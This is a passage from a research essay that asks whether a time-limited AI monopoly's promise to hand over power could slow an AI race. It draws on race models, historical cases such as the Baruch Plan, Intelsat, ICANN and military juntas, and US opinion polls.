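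gap × opponent's effort ÷ (combined effort)² = 1,

which means that two equal racers each spend a quarter of the gap.

| What both racers expect | Winner gets | Loser gets | Gap | Effort by each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | 100 | 0 | 100 | 25 |
| A 60–40 division that has an even chance of holding | 80 | 20 | 60 | 15 |
| A 60–40 division that is certain to hold | 60 | 40 | 20 | 5 |

Without a promise, the racers together use up half the value of the prize, and each can expect to end up with 25. A fully believed promise raises that expected payoff to 45.

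This assumes that the racers are equally able and value the outcomes alike, and that one of them is certain to win. The result largely holds when their abilities differ. If one racer's effort counted three times as much as the other's, each would spend about 19 without a promise and about 4 with one.

It matters much more that the promise binds whichever side wins. If only the host promises, it gets 60 for winning and nothing for losing, while the rival gets 100 for winning and 40 for losing. Winning is then worth 60 more than losing to each side, so each spends 15. The race slows, but after subtracting what they spend, the host can expect only 15 and the rival 55. The host would get more with no promise, so a host that worries only about the division of power has good reason not to promise alone.

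Unequal belief in the promise also causes trouble. If one side is sure the promise will hold and the other gives it an even chance, the believer spends about 4 and the doubter about 11, so the doubter wins three times in four.

### From effort to danger

In the contest, effort is wasteful but harmless, whereas most people who worry about an AI race fear that the racers will skimp on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that much of the later work starts from. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without disaster. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus safety wins.

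The model calls the gap between winning and losing "enmity". At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't care who succeeds. If nobody knows how able anyone is, the teams choose a safety level of

range of ability ÷ (enmity × number of teams),

up to a maximum of 1. The range of ability measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks.

A handover promise would work by lowering enmity. Under the 60–40 division, losing is a third worse than winning, so enmity falls from 1 to one third. With two teams and a range of 0.5, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

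| | Nobody knows anyone's ability | Everyone knows everyone's ability |
|---|---|---|
| No promise | 75% | 83% |
| A 60–40 promise with an even chance of holding | 67% | 78% |
| A 60–40 promise that is certain to hold | 25% | 52% |

The half-believed promise cut effort by two fifths in the contest, but here it barely lowers the danger. To make the race safer, a project would need to make a promise that its rivals trusted a good deal.

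The right-hand column shows a problem with building that trust through inspections. Inspectors who checked the handover machinery might also reveal how far each side had got, and when the two leading teams know they are close, each has a strong reason to take risks. In the example, going from a half-believed promise between secretive teams to a fully believed one between open teams lowers the danger from 67 to 52 percent. That reduction is worthwhile, but it would be much larger if inspectors could check the machinery without exposing the AI.

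In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot make binding commitments. Each team chooses its own safety level, and the enmity between teams is taken as given. The model can therefore be used to estimate how a promise would affect the race if it were believed, but not whether anyone would believe it.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and participants also responded to what their opponents had just done. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. If so, a promise matters most to whoever is losing, and its terms for the loser may matter more than its limits on the winner.

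### Would anyone want to race alone?

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that governments have misread the game. Many people treat an AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. The paper calls it a trust dilemma. Each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (The paper's table lists those last two figures in an unusual order, but its argument requires this reading.)

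With this game's payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The paper therefore argues that inspections could prevent a race even if they were far from perfect.

The paper argues that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake. Inspections can work without changing the payoffs, because they only need to show each side that the other is holding back. A promised handover is harder to inspect because it lies in the future, so inspectors can examine only the mechanisms meant to carry it out.

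The argument depends mostly on the racer's payoff of 2. That figure is low because, in the paper's account, even a successful racer would probably face war, loss of control or the ruin of its own democracy. A leader who expects to avoid all three would put the figure well above 10 and be back in a prisoner's dilemma.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) starts from that less comfortable assumption. In its example, a country values survival alone at 1 and full control over the future at another 4. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both countries pause, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both do. After development costs, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does.

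Adding a 60–40 division of control to Gan's figures changes the game:

| Promise | Both pause | Race alone | Pause while the other races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Even chance of holding | 2.5 | 2.56 | 1.24 | 1.0 |
| Certain to hold | 2.5 | 1.92 | 1.88 | 1.0 |

If the promise is certain to hold, each country does better by pausing even if the other races, because a two-country race is so dangerous and the country that pauses will receive 40 percent of the control anyway. Pausing is the better choice if both countries think the promise has more than about a 55 percent chance of holding. At 50 percent, racing alone is still slightly better than pausing together, so each country would like to be the only one racing. This could lead to a standoff in which each waits for the other to give way.

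So a promise could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game in which nobody wants to race, but only if it did what *The Manhattan Trap* says promises can't do. Gan's own solution doesn't need a promise about future power. The countries pay for inspectors, and each threatens to resume development if it catches the other cheating.

### Prizes, patience and punishment

How much a smaller prize slows a race depends on what else makes the competitors hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies instead of two countries. Its main scenario assumes that the companies put half their computing power into making AI more capable, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The prize for commercial leadership is half of what they stand to gain. Reducing it to a quarter cuts the share of computing power spent on this research to 8.4 percent and the chance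 of catastrophe to 49 percent.

If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall to 12 percent. A common speed limit would bring it down to 6 percent. Without the prize, the companies still go somewhat too fast because each counts only its own share of the danger it creates. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, this disregard for the danger to others explains more of the haste, on average, than the prize does. A handover promise wouldn't remove that disregard, because a state with no interest in ruling can still ignore the danger it imposes on others.

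These companies can't bind one another, and they take the size of the prize as given. Gan also tests what happens if one company slows down alone. When it cuts its research to the common speed limit, the other two reduce theirs only from 50 to 35 percent, and the industry gets 27 percent of the safety benefit of a rule that binds everyone.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) also assumes no binding commitments, but it models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Disaster becomes possible when AI outruns safety research. The companies race if the danger is small, but if it is large, fear of disaster makes them hold back without any agreement. When the danger is moderate, either outcome can sustain itself, and which one occurs depends largely on what each company expects of the other. In that case, a handover promise too weak to change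 everyone's incentives might still help by giving both sides a reason to expect restraint. It would help less if they could hide their best systems, because Fudenberg and Koh find that a delay in revealing new capabilities makes restraint harder to sustain.

*Who's Driving?* (Young 2025) assumes the enforcement that these models leave out. Developers share their model weights and submit to random audits that detect 80 percent of cheating, and automatic sanctions follow within 72 hours of a confirmed breach. Cooperation lasts if audits are affordable, sharing knowledge is valuable enough and the punishment outweighs the gain from cheating. But the threat of punishment works only if there is always another round in which to carry it out. A developer that gained a decisive strategic advantage would end the game, so the model fits the years before that point much better than it fits the day of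 the handover.

### How a promise could make the race faster

Hosting the project during the interim period is itself worth competing for. In the previous section, the rival counted five years under a dominant host as a loss of 20, even if the host left on time. If hosting for those years is worth a gain of 20, the gap between winning and losing under a 60–40 promise that is certain to hold grows from 20 to 60. Each side then spends 15 on the race instead of 5, as much as it would if the promise had only a 50% chance of holding. Leaders who also expect to choose the AI's values before the deadline may put the gain much higher.

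Vague terms, like those MacAskill's draft treaty leaves to later talks, can also speed up the race. Forethought's paper on early agreements warns that whoever is stronger when a temporary deal expires will get better terms, so both sides may race for position beforehand, and the original deal may unravel. If everyone expects the stronger side to leave the talks with 90 and the weaker with 10, the gap is 80 and each side spends 20 on the race, so a promise to negotiate achieves little more than no promise would.

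A state could join the scramble without breaking any limit on AI training, by building factories, power stations and robots that would give it more bargaining power. Other states would see this and do the same, probably long before the final year.

Leaving terms open can also help states reach an agreement, as the same paper acknowledges. The 1959 Antarctic Treaty provided for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories didn't know how valuable Antarctica's resources would be, and that provision may have made the treaty possible. The default terms that MacAskill's treaty lacks would help here too, because they would limit how much a party could gain at the talks from extra strength.

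A rival that believes the promise might also keep racing in secret. Suppose it trusts the host to share power but doesn't intend to share if it wins. It would get 100 for winning and, because of the promise, 40 for losing. If the host believes the deal and slows down, spending 5, the rival does best to spend about 12, and it wins 71 percent of the time. If being caught sent both sides back to the race without a promise, inspectors would have to catch such cheating at least 56 percent of the time to deter it.

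Detecting a secret AI programme may become harder every month. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development while their stocks of computers keep growing. A country six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up if it started when the pause began, but less than six if it started two years later. Inspectors would have less time to find the work, so they would have to search harder. In his main example, after about 19 months, deterring a secret programme costs more than the agreement is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, still well short of a five-year interim period. Rivals would find it harder to catch up with a centralized project that kept advancing than with a paused one, but they would also have more reason to try.

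Finally, leaders can use a promise to share as an argument for winning the race. The physicist Max Tegmark's essay *The Hopium Wars* quotes more of Dario Amodei's plan, in which democracies would gain military superiority partly by "scaling quickly" and would offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported them. A leader who sincerely means to share, and is sure that the rival wouldn't, can conclude that they have a duty to move fast. The promise may also reassure people who would otherwise have slowed the project.

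Tegmark thinks this would push China to race too, and that both sides would cut corners. He calls the result a suicide race, because nobody yet knows how to control AGI and both sides would lose massively if either built it. If he is right, winning is already no better than losing, so dividing the winnings more fairly wouldn't matter. Persuading leaders of the danger would do more to slow them, and a generous handover treaty could even make winning look safer than it is.

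### Sharing the wealth but keeping the control

Governments would find it much easier to promise money than power, and both Amodei's plan and MacAskill's treaty mostly offer outsiders benefits instead of control. Companies could make a similar promise through a windfall clause, which commits them to give away part of any enormous future profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) studies such a clause by building on Armstrong and colleagues' model.

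Whether this would slow a race depends on what the racers want. Suppose that control accounts for 70 of the 100 at stake and wealth for 30. Dividing the wealth equally leaves a gap of 70 between winning and losing, so each side's effort is 17.5. Dividing only control, 60–40, leaves a gap of 44 and an effort of 11. For a company that cares mostly about profit, the proportions might be reversed. Sharing the wealth would then reduce effort to 7.5, while sharing control would reduce it only to 19.

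Wealth has a great advantage over control because AI could create much more of it. A small share of a vastly larger economy might make every loser richer than it is today, at little cost to the winner. Control can't grow this way, because a country can gain a larger say only if others accept a smaller one.

Being rich would also give everyone more to lose in a catastrophe, but this alone would do little to slow the race. In Gan's example, the value of survival apart from control would have to rise from 1 to more than 8, over twice the value of control itself, before a country preferred pausing together to racing alone. A 60–40 division of control has the same effect if both countries think the division is somewhat more likely than not to hold.

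A promise to share wealth also has to hold after one side has won. Courts can make a company honour a windfall clause, but a government with a decisive strategic advantage could stop paying rival states at any time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists benefit sharing and credible non-aggression together as possible ways for rival states to move from threats of sabotage to a verified agreement. Pairing them makes sense because payments alone won't do much to reassure a state that fears coercion.

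Sharing wealth early could still help. The project could send money, medicines or access to its models every month, and outsiders would see at once if it stopped. Smaller countries with no hope of winning the race might accept this. But the United States and China each fear what the other would do with control, and neither could count on the benefits continuing unless it shared that control.

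## What past promises to hand over power show

The models of attack and racing take the chance that a promise will hold as an input. Nobody can measure that chance for an AI project, but governments have promised to give up power before, and some did. The useful facts in each case are what the government promised, what would have made it comply, how others reacted, and whether it kept its word.

### The atomic monopoly

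In 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On June 14 the financier Bernard Baruch, its delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, offered to transfer that monopoly to an international body. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) proposed an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity in the world and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

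The dispute that followed was largely about the order of the steps. Countries would first have to agree on a system of control, get it working and fix punishments for violations. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the Authority everything it knew about producing atomic energy. It would disclose its secrets gradually, releasing enough during the talks for others to understand the proposals and more once countries had ratified the treaty. *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), an American study from that March, had already suggested at least four points at which to disclose information.

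Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto penalties. Baruch insisted on removing that veto for atomic violations because there would be no time for debate. He estimated that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Leaders who seized an AI project's data centres might not face that delay, because the AI would already be running.

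These punishments targeted countries that built bombs illegally. They would have done much less to make the United States disarm, since its own bombs would become illegal only on the date set by the treaty's timetable. Baruch left that timetable to a future charter. He also made the whole offer subject to American constitutional processes, so the Senate could have refused to ratify the treaty.

Smith (1946) reported in a diplomatic telegram that other delegates had announced their governments' approval. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead an agreement to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviets argued that talks couldn't be fair while the United States could use its monopoly to coerce everyone else. Neither side changed its position for six months. In the end the Soviet Union was unwilling to give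 up its veto and abstained.

Each side had good reason to fear going first. Under the American plan, the Soviets would have opened their mines and plants to inspectors while the United States still had its bombs. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check what the Soviets were building. The UN resolution that set up the commission called for both control and disarmament, in stages that would each build enough confidence for the next, but left open which should come first.

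Even full disarmament wouldn't have made the two countries equal. American scientists would still have known how to build a bomb, and Baruch thought it might take another country several years to produce one from scratch. An AI handover has a similar problem because leaders who surrender a model may keep the people and methods that produced it.

Perhaps no sequence would have satisfied Moscow. *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, the University of Maryland Digital Archive's collection of documents on the Soviet response, describes Stalin and Molotov in its introduction as paying careful attention to the Soviet position without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible, or even desirable. So the plan's failure doesn't prove that a better promise would have worked. Because the treaty never took effect, nobody found out whether the United States would have kept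 its word.

Baruch accepted the principle behind the Soviet objection. Explaining why the United States needed guarantees before it disarmed, he said that before a country gives up a winning weapon, "it must have more than words to reassure it." The Soviet Union could have made the same argument about opening its territory to inspectors, because the plan gave it little more than words about what the United States would do at the end of the process.

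### Satellites

The United States kept its promise to its partners in Intelsat, the satellite consortium on which MacAskill modelled his draft treaty. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964 to own and run a global communications system together. The terms heavily favoured the United States, which in return committed to negotiating permanent terms later. The permanent terms took effect in 1973.

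| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, and never below 50.5% | At most 40%, however much the country used the system |
| Manager of the system | COMSAT, an American company | Intelsat itself, after a transition that lasted until 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, through an agreed procedure |

The other members had some power even under the interim terms. For fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed 12.5 percent of the votes beyond its own, which it couldn't get without at least one European country. For some of these, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 percent, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, the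 members made most decisions unanimously.

The interim agreements required the American government to convene talks. The permanent terms had to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, protect existing investments and let every party contribute to policy. None of these conditions required the American share of the votes to fall. The United States lost its voting majority even though this was a promise to negotiate, much like the one that makes MacAskill's treaty look weak.

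Forethought's explanation is that everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink. The Europeans had considered threatening to build a rival system, realized their technology wasn't good enough, and negotiated as a bloc for the best deal they could get. They accepted poor terms in 1964 partly because they expected to bargain from a stronger position later. The American negotiators expected this too, and tried to make the interim period last as long as possible.

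The United States also needed other countries from the beginning. The system required ground stations on their soil and radio frequencies allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. Washington also wanted the project to win over developing countries during the Cold War, and imposing a system on them would have undermined that aim. The Soviet Union launched a competitor, Intersputnik, in 1971, but it stayed small.

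The talks were still slow. They began in February 1969 and needed three conferences, and Japan and Australia proposed a compromise along the way. The terms took effect four years after the talks began. MacAskill's five-year limit allows only slightly more time to settle a much harder question.

Forethought thinks the United States was willing to trade long-term influence for speed and control over early decisions, above all the choice of satellite. In an AI project, the early decisions might include what values to give the AI. A host that made those decisions alone could then give up its majority on schedule without losing much.

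### Internet names and addresses

The United States also took 18 years to carry out a promise that it had expected to complete in about two. Through a contract, its government oversaw the central records of internet names and addresses, which computers need to find one another. In July 1997 President Clinton directed the Commerce Department to privatize this system. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) published the policy in *Management of Internet Names and Addresses* (1998). A private non-profit corporation, which became ICANN, would take over the system.

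InternetNews' *U.S. to Hand Domain System Reins Over to Private Body* reported that the U.S. government planned to phase out its role in the domain name system by September 30, 2000. Tech Monitor reported that the government hoped to leave even sooner. The European Commission (1998) wanted a more international approach and urged governments to help European organisations take part in the new corporation.

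In 2014 NTIA announced that it meant to give up its role, but the United States kept its contract with ICANN past the planned date. In August 2015 the agency extended the contract to September 2016, with options for up to three more years (Digital Watch, *IANA transition and ICANN accountability*). Strickling (2016), who ran the agency, told a Senate committee that outside experts in corporate governance had reviewed the plan for holding ICANN to account and found it sound. He intended to let the contract expire "barring any significant impediment." Opponents then asked a federal court in Texas to intervene. The court refused, and the contract expired on October 1, 2016 (Strickling, 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*).

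Nothing clearly forced the United States to hand over its role. Operators of foreign networks could in principle have switched to a different set of records, but that would have risked splitting the internet. The government could have renewed the contract without facing a definite penalty. It probably helped most that the government was giving up very little, since its remaining role was mostly administrative.

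The way the contract ended is more instructive, because once officials had fixed an end date, the United States would lose control unless someone extended the contract or blocked the handover in court. This was still a weak safeguard, since the same officials could extend the contract whenever they liked, and in 2015 they did.

### Soldiers who promise elections

Military juntas promise to hand over power often enough for researchers to count the outcomes. In *Electoral Reversals*, Goemans and Marinov (2011) checked whether successful coups between 1960 and 2004 were followed by a competitive election within five years. They counted an election as competitive if opposition parties could run and the leader's own office was at stake.

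| Period | Successful coups | Followed by a competitive election within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1990 | 167 | 25% |
| 1991–2004 | 43 | 74% |

The Monkey Cage's *Coups and Democracy* (2012), which summarizes a later draft, puts the share after 1991 at two thirds. The exact figure is therefore uncertain, but the change is large either way. In 76 percent of the later cases with data, the coup leader was out of power after the election, and observers judged 82 percent of the elections they monitored free and fair. These figures include elections that no junta had promised, so they measure how often soldiers gave way to voters, which isn't quite the same as how often they kept their word.

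Goemans and Marinov think foreign aid explains the change. During the Cold War, a junta that annoyed one superpower could turn to the other. Then Soviet aid ended, and the European Union and the United States began to withhold money from coup leaders who didn't hold elections. The major who led Niger's 1999 coup ran a government that relied on aid for about 80 percent of its operating budget, and he quickly assured the European Union that elections would come soon and asked for money. After the Cold War, countries that depended more on Western aid held elections sooner after a coup. Goemans and Marinov found no such link in the years before 1990, which makes it less likely that some other feature of poor countries explains the pattern.

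They describe the soldiers' decision with a simple model. A leader who stays and survives gets a payoff of 1, while one who stays and loses power gets 0. Holding elections gives the leader whatever the voters' preferred policies are worth to him, somewhere between 0 and 1. He stays if

chance of surviving without elections > value of the outcome under elections.

Suppose a general values the voters' choice 60 percent as much as keeping power. If he has an 80 percent chance of surviving without elections, he stays. If losing aid would leave him unable to pay his troops and cut that chance to 50 percent, he holds elections.

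The rule may also have changed who staged coups. *A coup for democracy?* (Goemans 2014) points out that an officer who expects to have to hold elections has little reason to seize power unless he would like the result. Coups became rarer after 1992, and the officers who still staged them were probably more willing to leave. So the rise from 25 to 74 percent may have happened partly because officers who were unwilling to leave never took power, and not only because donors pushed leaders out. A credible handover commitment could similarly give anyone who wanted to rule permanently less reason to seek the leadership of an AI project.

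Goemans also mentions that General Salou Djibo, who took power in Niger in 2010, secured immunity for himself and his fellow plotters before holding elections. Immunity makes leaving office less frightening, so in the model it raises the value a ruler places on the outcome under elections. The penalties and locks in most handover proposals don't make leaving less frightening.

Elections aren't the same as democracy, though, because rulers can hold them for show and rig them. A study cited on Oxford University Press's blog (2016) found that most countries that had coups after 1991 ended up with some form of autocracy rather than a stable democracy.

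The recent record in Africa is much worse than the one for 1991–2004. After Mali's coup in August 2020, the transition was supposed to last 18 months, according to Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026). The junta later agreed with the West African bloc ECOWAS to hold a presidential election in February 2024. In September 2023 it postponed that election too, according to Cameroon Tribune's *Mali : la présidentielle reportée*. In 2025 it dissolved all political parties, and then its leader, Assimi Goïta, signed a law giving himself five more years in office. Africanews' *Bill granting head of Mali's junta, Gen. Assimi Goita, five more years* (2025) reports that he can renew this term "as many times as necessary" without an election.

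*Burkina Faso's Cancelled Democracy* (Firmin, 2026) reports that Captain Ibrahim Traoré took power in 2022 and promised elections by June 2024. His junta then postponed any transition to 2029, and in April 2026 he told people to forget about democracy. In Guinea-Bissau, soldiers who seized power in November 2025 scheduled a presidential election for December 2026. On the first anniversary of their coup, they moved it to November 2028 (allAfrica, *Guinea-Bissau Junta Pushes Elections to 2028, Extending Rule By Two Years*, 2026). By then they had expanded the president's powers through a referendum and barred the ousted president, who planned to run, from returning to the country.

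Other leaders held the elections they had promised but stayed in power. Guinea's coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, won a presidential election in December 2025 with 86.7 percent of the vote, according to Africa in Fact's *Instability in Africa's coup belt*. Chad's vote also left its military ruler in charge, and Inclusive Peace's *Sahel Military Rule 2025 Status Update* (2026) says observers saw it as neither free nor fair. An AI project's leaders could similarly hand control to a council they had filled with their own supporters.

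By Goemans's reasoning, donors could push juntas out in the 1990s because the juntas had no other source of support. Juntas may now have one. Traoré and Goïta both visited Moscow in 2025. The visits fit the idea that an alternative patron makes a promise easier to break, but they don't prove that Russia has replaced what Western donors could withhold.

### What the kept promises had in common

One hypothesis is that leaders keep a promise to hand over power if outsiders still control something the leaders need when the promise falls due. The cases support this fairly well, but they also support the simpler idea that leaders keep promises when they lose little by doing so.

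| Promise | What the leaders still needed from others | What they would give up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Little, while the monopoly lasted | The only atomic bombs in the world | Never took effect |
| Intelsat | Ground stations, radio frequencies and willing partners | A majority of the votes, as their technical lead shrank | Kept |
| Internet oversight | Other countries' acceptance of the system | A mostly administrative role | Kept, 16 years late |
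| Aid-dependent juntas, 1991–2004 | Money to run the state | Control of the state | Elections usually followed |
| Recent African juntas | Possibly less, if they had found new patrons | Control of the state | Mostly broken, or kept only in form |

The internet case fits the leverage hypothesis least well. Outsiders had little leverage over the United States, but it gave up control anyway. So leverage may not be necessary when little is at stake. In 1946, leverage wasn't enough to produce an agreement. The Soviet Union had considerable bargaining power because it could refuse inspections and build its own bomb, but it had no way to ensure that the Americans would disarm at the end of the process.

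The juntas are the best evidence for leverage, because a general who leaves office may lose his income, his protection and perhaps his freedom. Most coups after 1991 led to elections, which suggests that outside pressure can matter even when rulers have this much to lose. The comparison with the recent juntas is weaker evidence, since more has changed than their choice of patrons. Inclusive Peace notes that military rule remains popular in the Sahel despite worsening security, so these leaders may also face less pressure at home.

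This evidence is thin. Intelsat and the internet are only two cases, and if every promise had an even chance of being kept regardless of what outsiders could do, there would be a one-in-four chance that both were kept. The cases weren't chosen at random either. Forethought studied Intelsat because it looked like a feasible model for AI, partly because it had worked, and people remember the Baruch Plan because so much depended on its failure. Less prominent promises that governments forgot are missing. The coup figures are more systematic, but the 43 later coups weren't independent tests, because the same few donors applied similar rules to many of them.

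### A promise from somebody who needs nobody

The first case is the closest to a centralized AI project. In 1946 the United States had a monopoly on an overwhelming weapon, the atomic bomb, and its promise to give up that monopoly didn't persuade the Soviet Union to sign an agreement. In the other cases, the leaders never had a decisive strategic advantage over the people who wanted them to leave.

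In Goemans and Marinov's model, threats to cut aid would have little effect on a leader with such an advantage. The general who valued the voters' choice at 0.6 held elections because losing aid would have cut his chance of survival to 50 percent. Suppose AI ran his army and his economy, so that he had a 95 percent chance of surviving even if donors withheld all aid. He would then stay in power unless he valued the voters' choice at more than 0.95, or almost as much as getting his own way.

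Intelsat's history is also less reassuring for an AI project, whose partners could lose bargaining power over time. The United States needed its satellite partners throughout and expected its lead over them to shrink, so they could wait for better terms. As Forethought notes, the United States would probably need others more at the start of an AI project, because it had the satellite technology itself but depends on foreign companies for advanced chips. That need could disappear as the project advanced, and partners who had waited would then get worse terms. Forethought leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment after one member had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

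Part of the lesson still applies, because the treaty's drafters can try to preserve outsiders' leverage where it wouldn't last naturally, by putting computing power abroad or giving other governments parts of the key. Intelsat's partners had similar leverage because the system needed ground stations in their countries. The drafters can also make handing over power more attractive by offering leaders immunity if they have been honest, an honoured role afterwards or a seat on the council. These incentives may help more than another penalty when penalties have stopped working. But a leader who gets a seat on the council gives up less power, so rivals would want the seat to carry few votes.

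These promises cannot show whether a self-enforcing handover would work, because none of them had a mechanism that acted without human consent. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto, but governments would still have had to carry out the punishments. The 1964 agreements required members to hold talks, but the members still had to reach a settlement. Donors had to decide to stop paying. The expiring internet contract came closest to enforcing itself, but it worked only because officials chose not to renew it.

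The leaders in these cases said that conditions weren't ready, and an enforcer would probably hear the same excuse at the deadline. Guinea-Bissau's decree said that the technical, material and financial conditions for credible elections were missing. Mali's junta cited technical reasons, including a dispute with a French company over data. allAfrica's *Guinea-Bissau Joins a List of Recent Coups in West Africa* reports that Niger's junta, which extended its rule by at least five years in March 2025, blamed jihadist violence. Some of these claims may be true, but they resemble the ones leaders make to prolong emergency powers.

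The United States also delayed its internet handover while others finished the plan, and then it gave up control. A machine that enforced the original date without exceptions would have transferred control in 2000, long before experts had reviewed the plan for holding ICANN to account. But one that allowed delays on the grounds of unreadiness would have let Guinea-Bissau's soldiers stay in power.

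The two delays differed in who judged whether the handover was ready. In 2016 ICANN, which was due to take control, told the American government that its preparations were done or would be by the deadline, and the government checked. In Guinea-Bissau the people who wanted to stay in power made the judgment alone. A handover treaty could therefore allow delays only at the request of the council that is due to take over, and limit how many it can request. The host government would then have to persuade, bribe or frighten the council into requesting a delay, which is harder than issuing a decree, but a government with overwhelming power could easily do it.

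## Would the public accept it?

Even if foreign governments accepted a handover treaty, voters in the host country could vote out the politicians who proposed it, or elect others who promised to withdraw from it. Pollsters know a good deal about how Americans feel about superintelligence, but much less about what would change their minds.

### What Americans have told pollsters

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports an autumn 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults. Respondents read a description of "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at nearly all mental work, and then judged reasons for and against building it. Sixty-five percent thought the concentration of power in whoever created it was a good reason not to build it.

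A believable handover would answer that objection, but not three others that were just as common: loss of control (66 percent), human extinction (66 percent), and the replacement of human decision-making (65 percent). Respondents also saw reasons to go ahead, and 59 percent thought competition with other countries was a good one.

Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), which summarizes the same survey, reports that 64 percent wanted superhuman AI either never built or delayed until proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the survey's description mentioned critics' warnings of "extreme risks", which may have raised the figure. But other pollsters got similar results with different methods. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) mostly asked 1,007 likely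 voters to choose between policies, each paired with the strongest objection to it. It reports that 82 percent wanted no smarter-than-human AI until developers had shown they could control it, and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off-switch.

In a September 2026 Bryson Gillette poll of 1,000 registered voters, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence and 61 percent thought humans would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The 58 percent result is about companies, so it doesn't show whether voters would prefer a government project.

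The public doesn't seem to trust politicians much either. In a poll of 2,140 adults described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), about eight in ten thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Yet only 31 percent approved of how President Trump was handling AI. Asked which party would handle AI better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent said neither could be trusted.

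Company leaders did worse, with 74 percent of Americans having little or no trust in them, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same poll, 52 percent worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. That is somewhat encouraging for a handover, which is meant to restrain people, but the promise would have to come from people most of the public distrusts.

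### Who should run it

In *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026) came closest to asking who should hold the power. In spring 2025 they asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common answer was "none of the above". Among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational partnership or a government-business partnership.

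Many of these people also wanted the United States to lead in AI. On a ten-point scale, 72 percent rated the importance of American leadership at six or higher, and 72 percent rated their concern about Chinese leadership just as highly. Many Americans may therefore be willing to share control, though probably not with China.

After accounting for age, income and other views, survey respondents who were five points more concerned about Chinese leadership had about twice the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above". That concern was not clearly linked to choosing a multinational partnership, but respondents who rated monitoring five points more important had almost three times the odds of choosing one. These are correlations, but they suggest that a government that sells its project as the way to beat China may attract the voters who least want to share the AI afterwards.

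All these surveys sampled Americans, so they don't measure whether Dutch or Korean voters would support supplying machines and chips to an American monopoly, or what Chinese citizens would think of one.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published survey appears to have asked people about a single AI project or about a monopoly with a time limit, so nobody knows how much public support a promise to hand over power would gain.

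An experiment could find out fairly cheaply. Researchers would randomly give each person one of five descriptions of how their country might develop superintelligence:

1. Companies compete, as they do now.
2. The government runs a permanent monopoly.
3. The government runs a five-year monopoly and promises to hand over control afterwards.
4. The government makes the same promise, and other governments hold split keys and off-switches.
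5. The government makes the same promise, and an AI that no single government can overrule carries it out.

The difference between the second and third groups would show how much a bare promise affects public acceptance. The fourth and fifth would show whether people like or dislike enforcement. In the three versions with a promise, researchers should also vary who receives the power: Congress, a council of allies, or a council that includes China.

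Researchers would need about 600 people per version, or 3,000 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in support from 40 to 48 percent. Detecting a rise to 45 percent would take about 1,500 per version. The survey should ask people whether they would support the project and whether they would block it if they easily could. Answering no to the first question and yes to the second would identify people who have only acquiesced.

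The second half of the experiment would test whether the public would help enforce the promise. Respondents would read that the deadline had passed and the leaders had stayed in power. Half would also read that the country had become much richer and safer as a result. Then everyone would say whether they would vote the leaders out.

### Would voters punish a broken promise?

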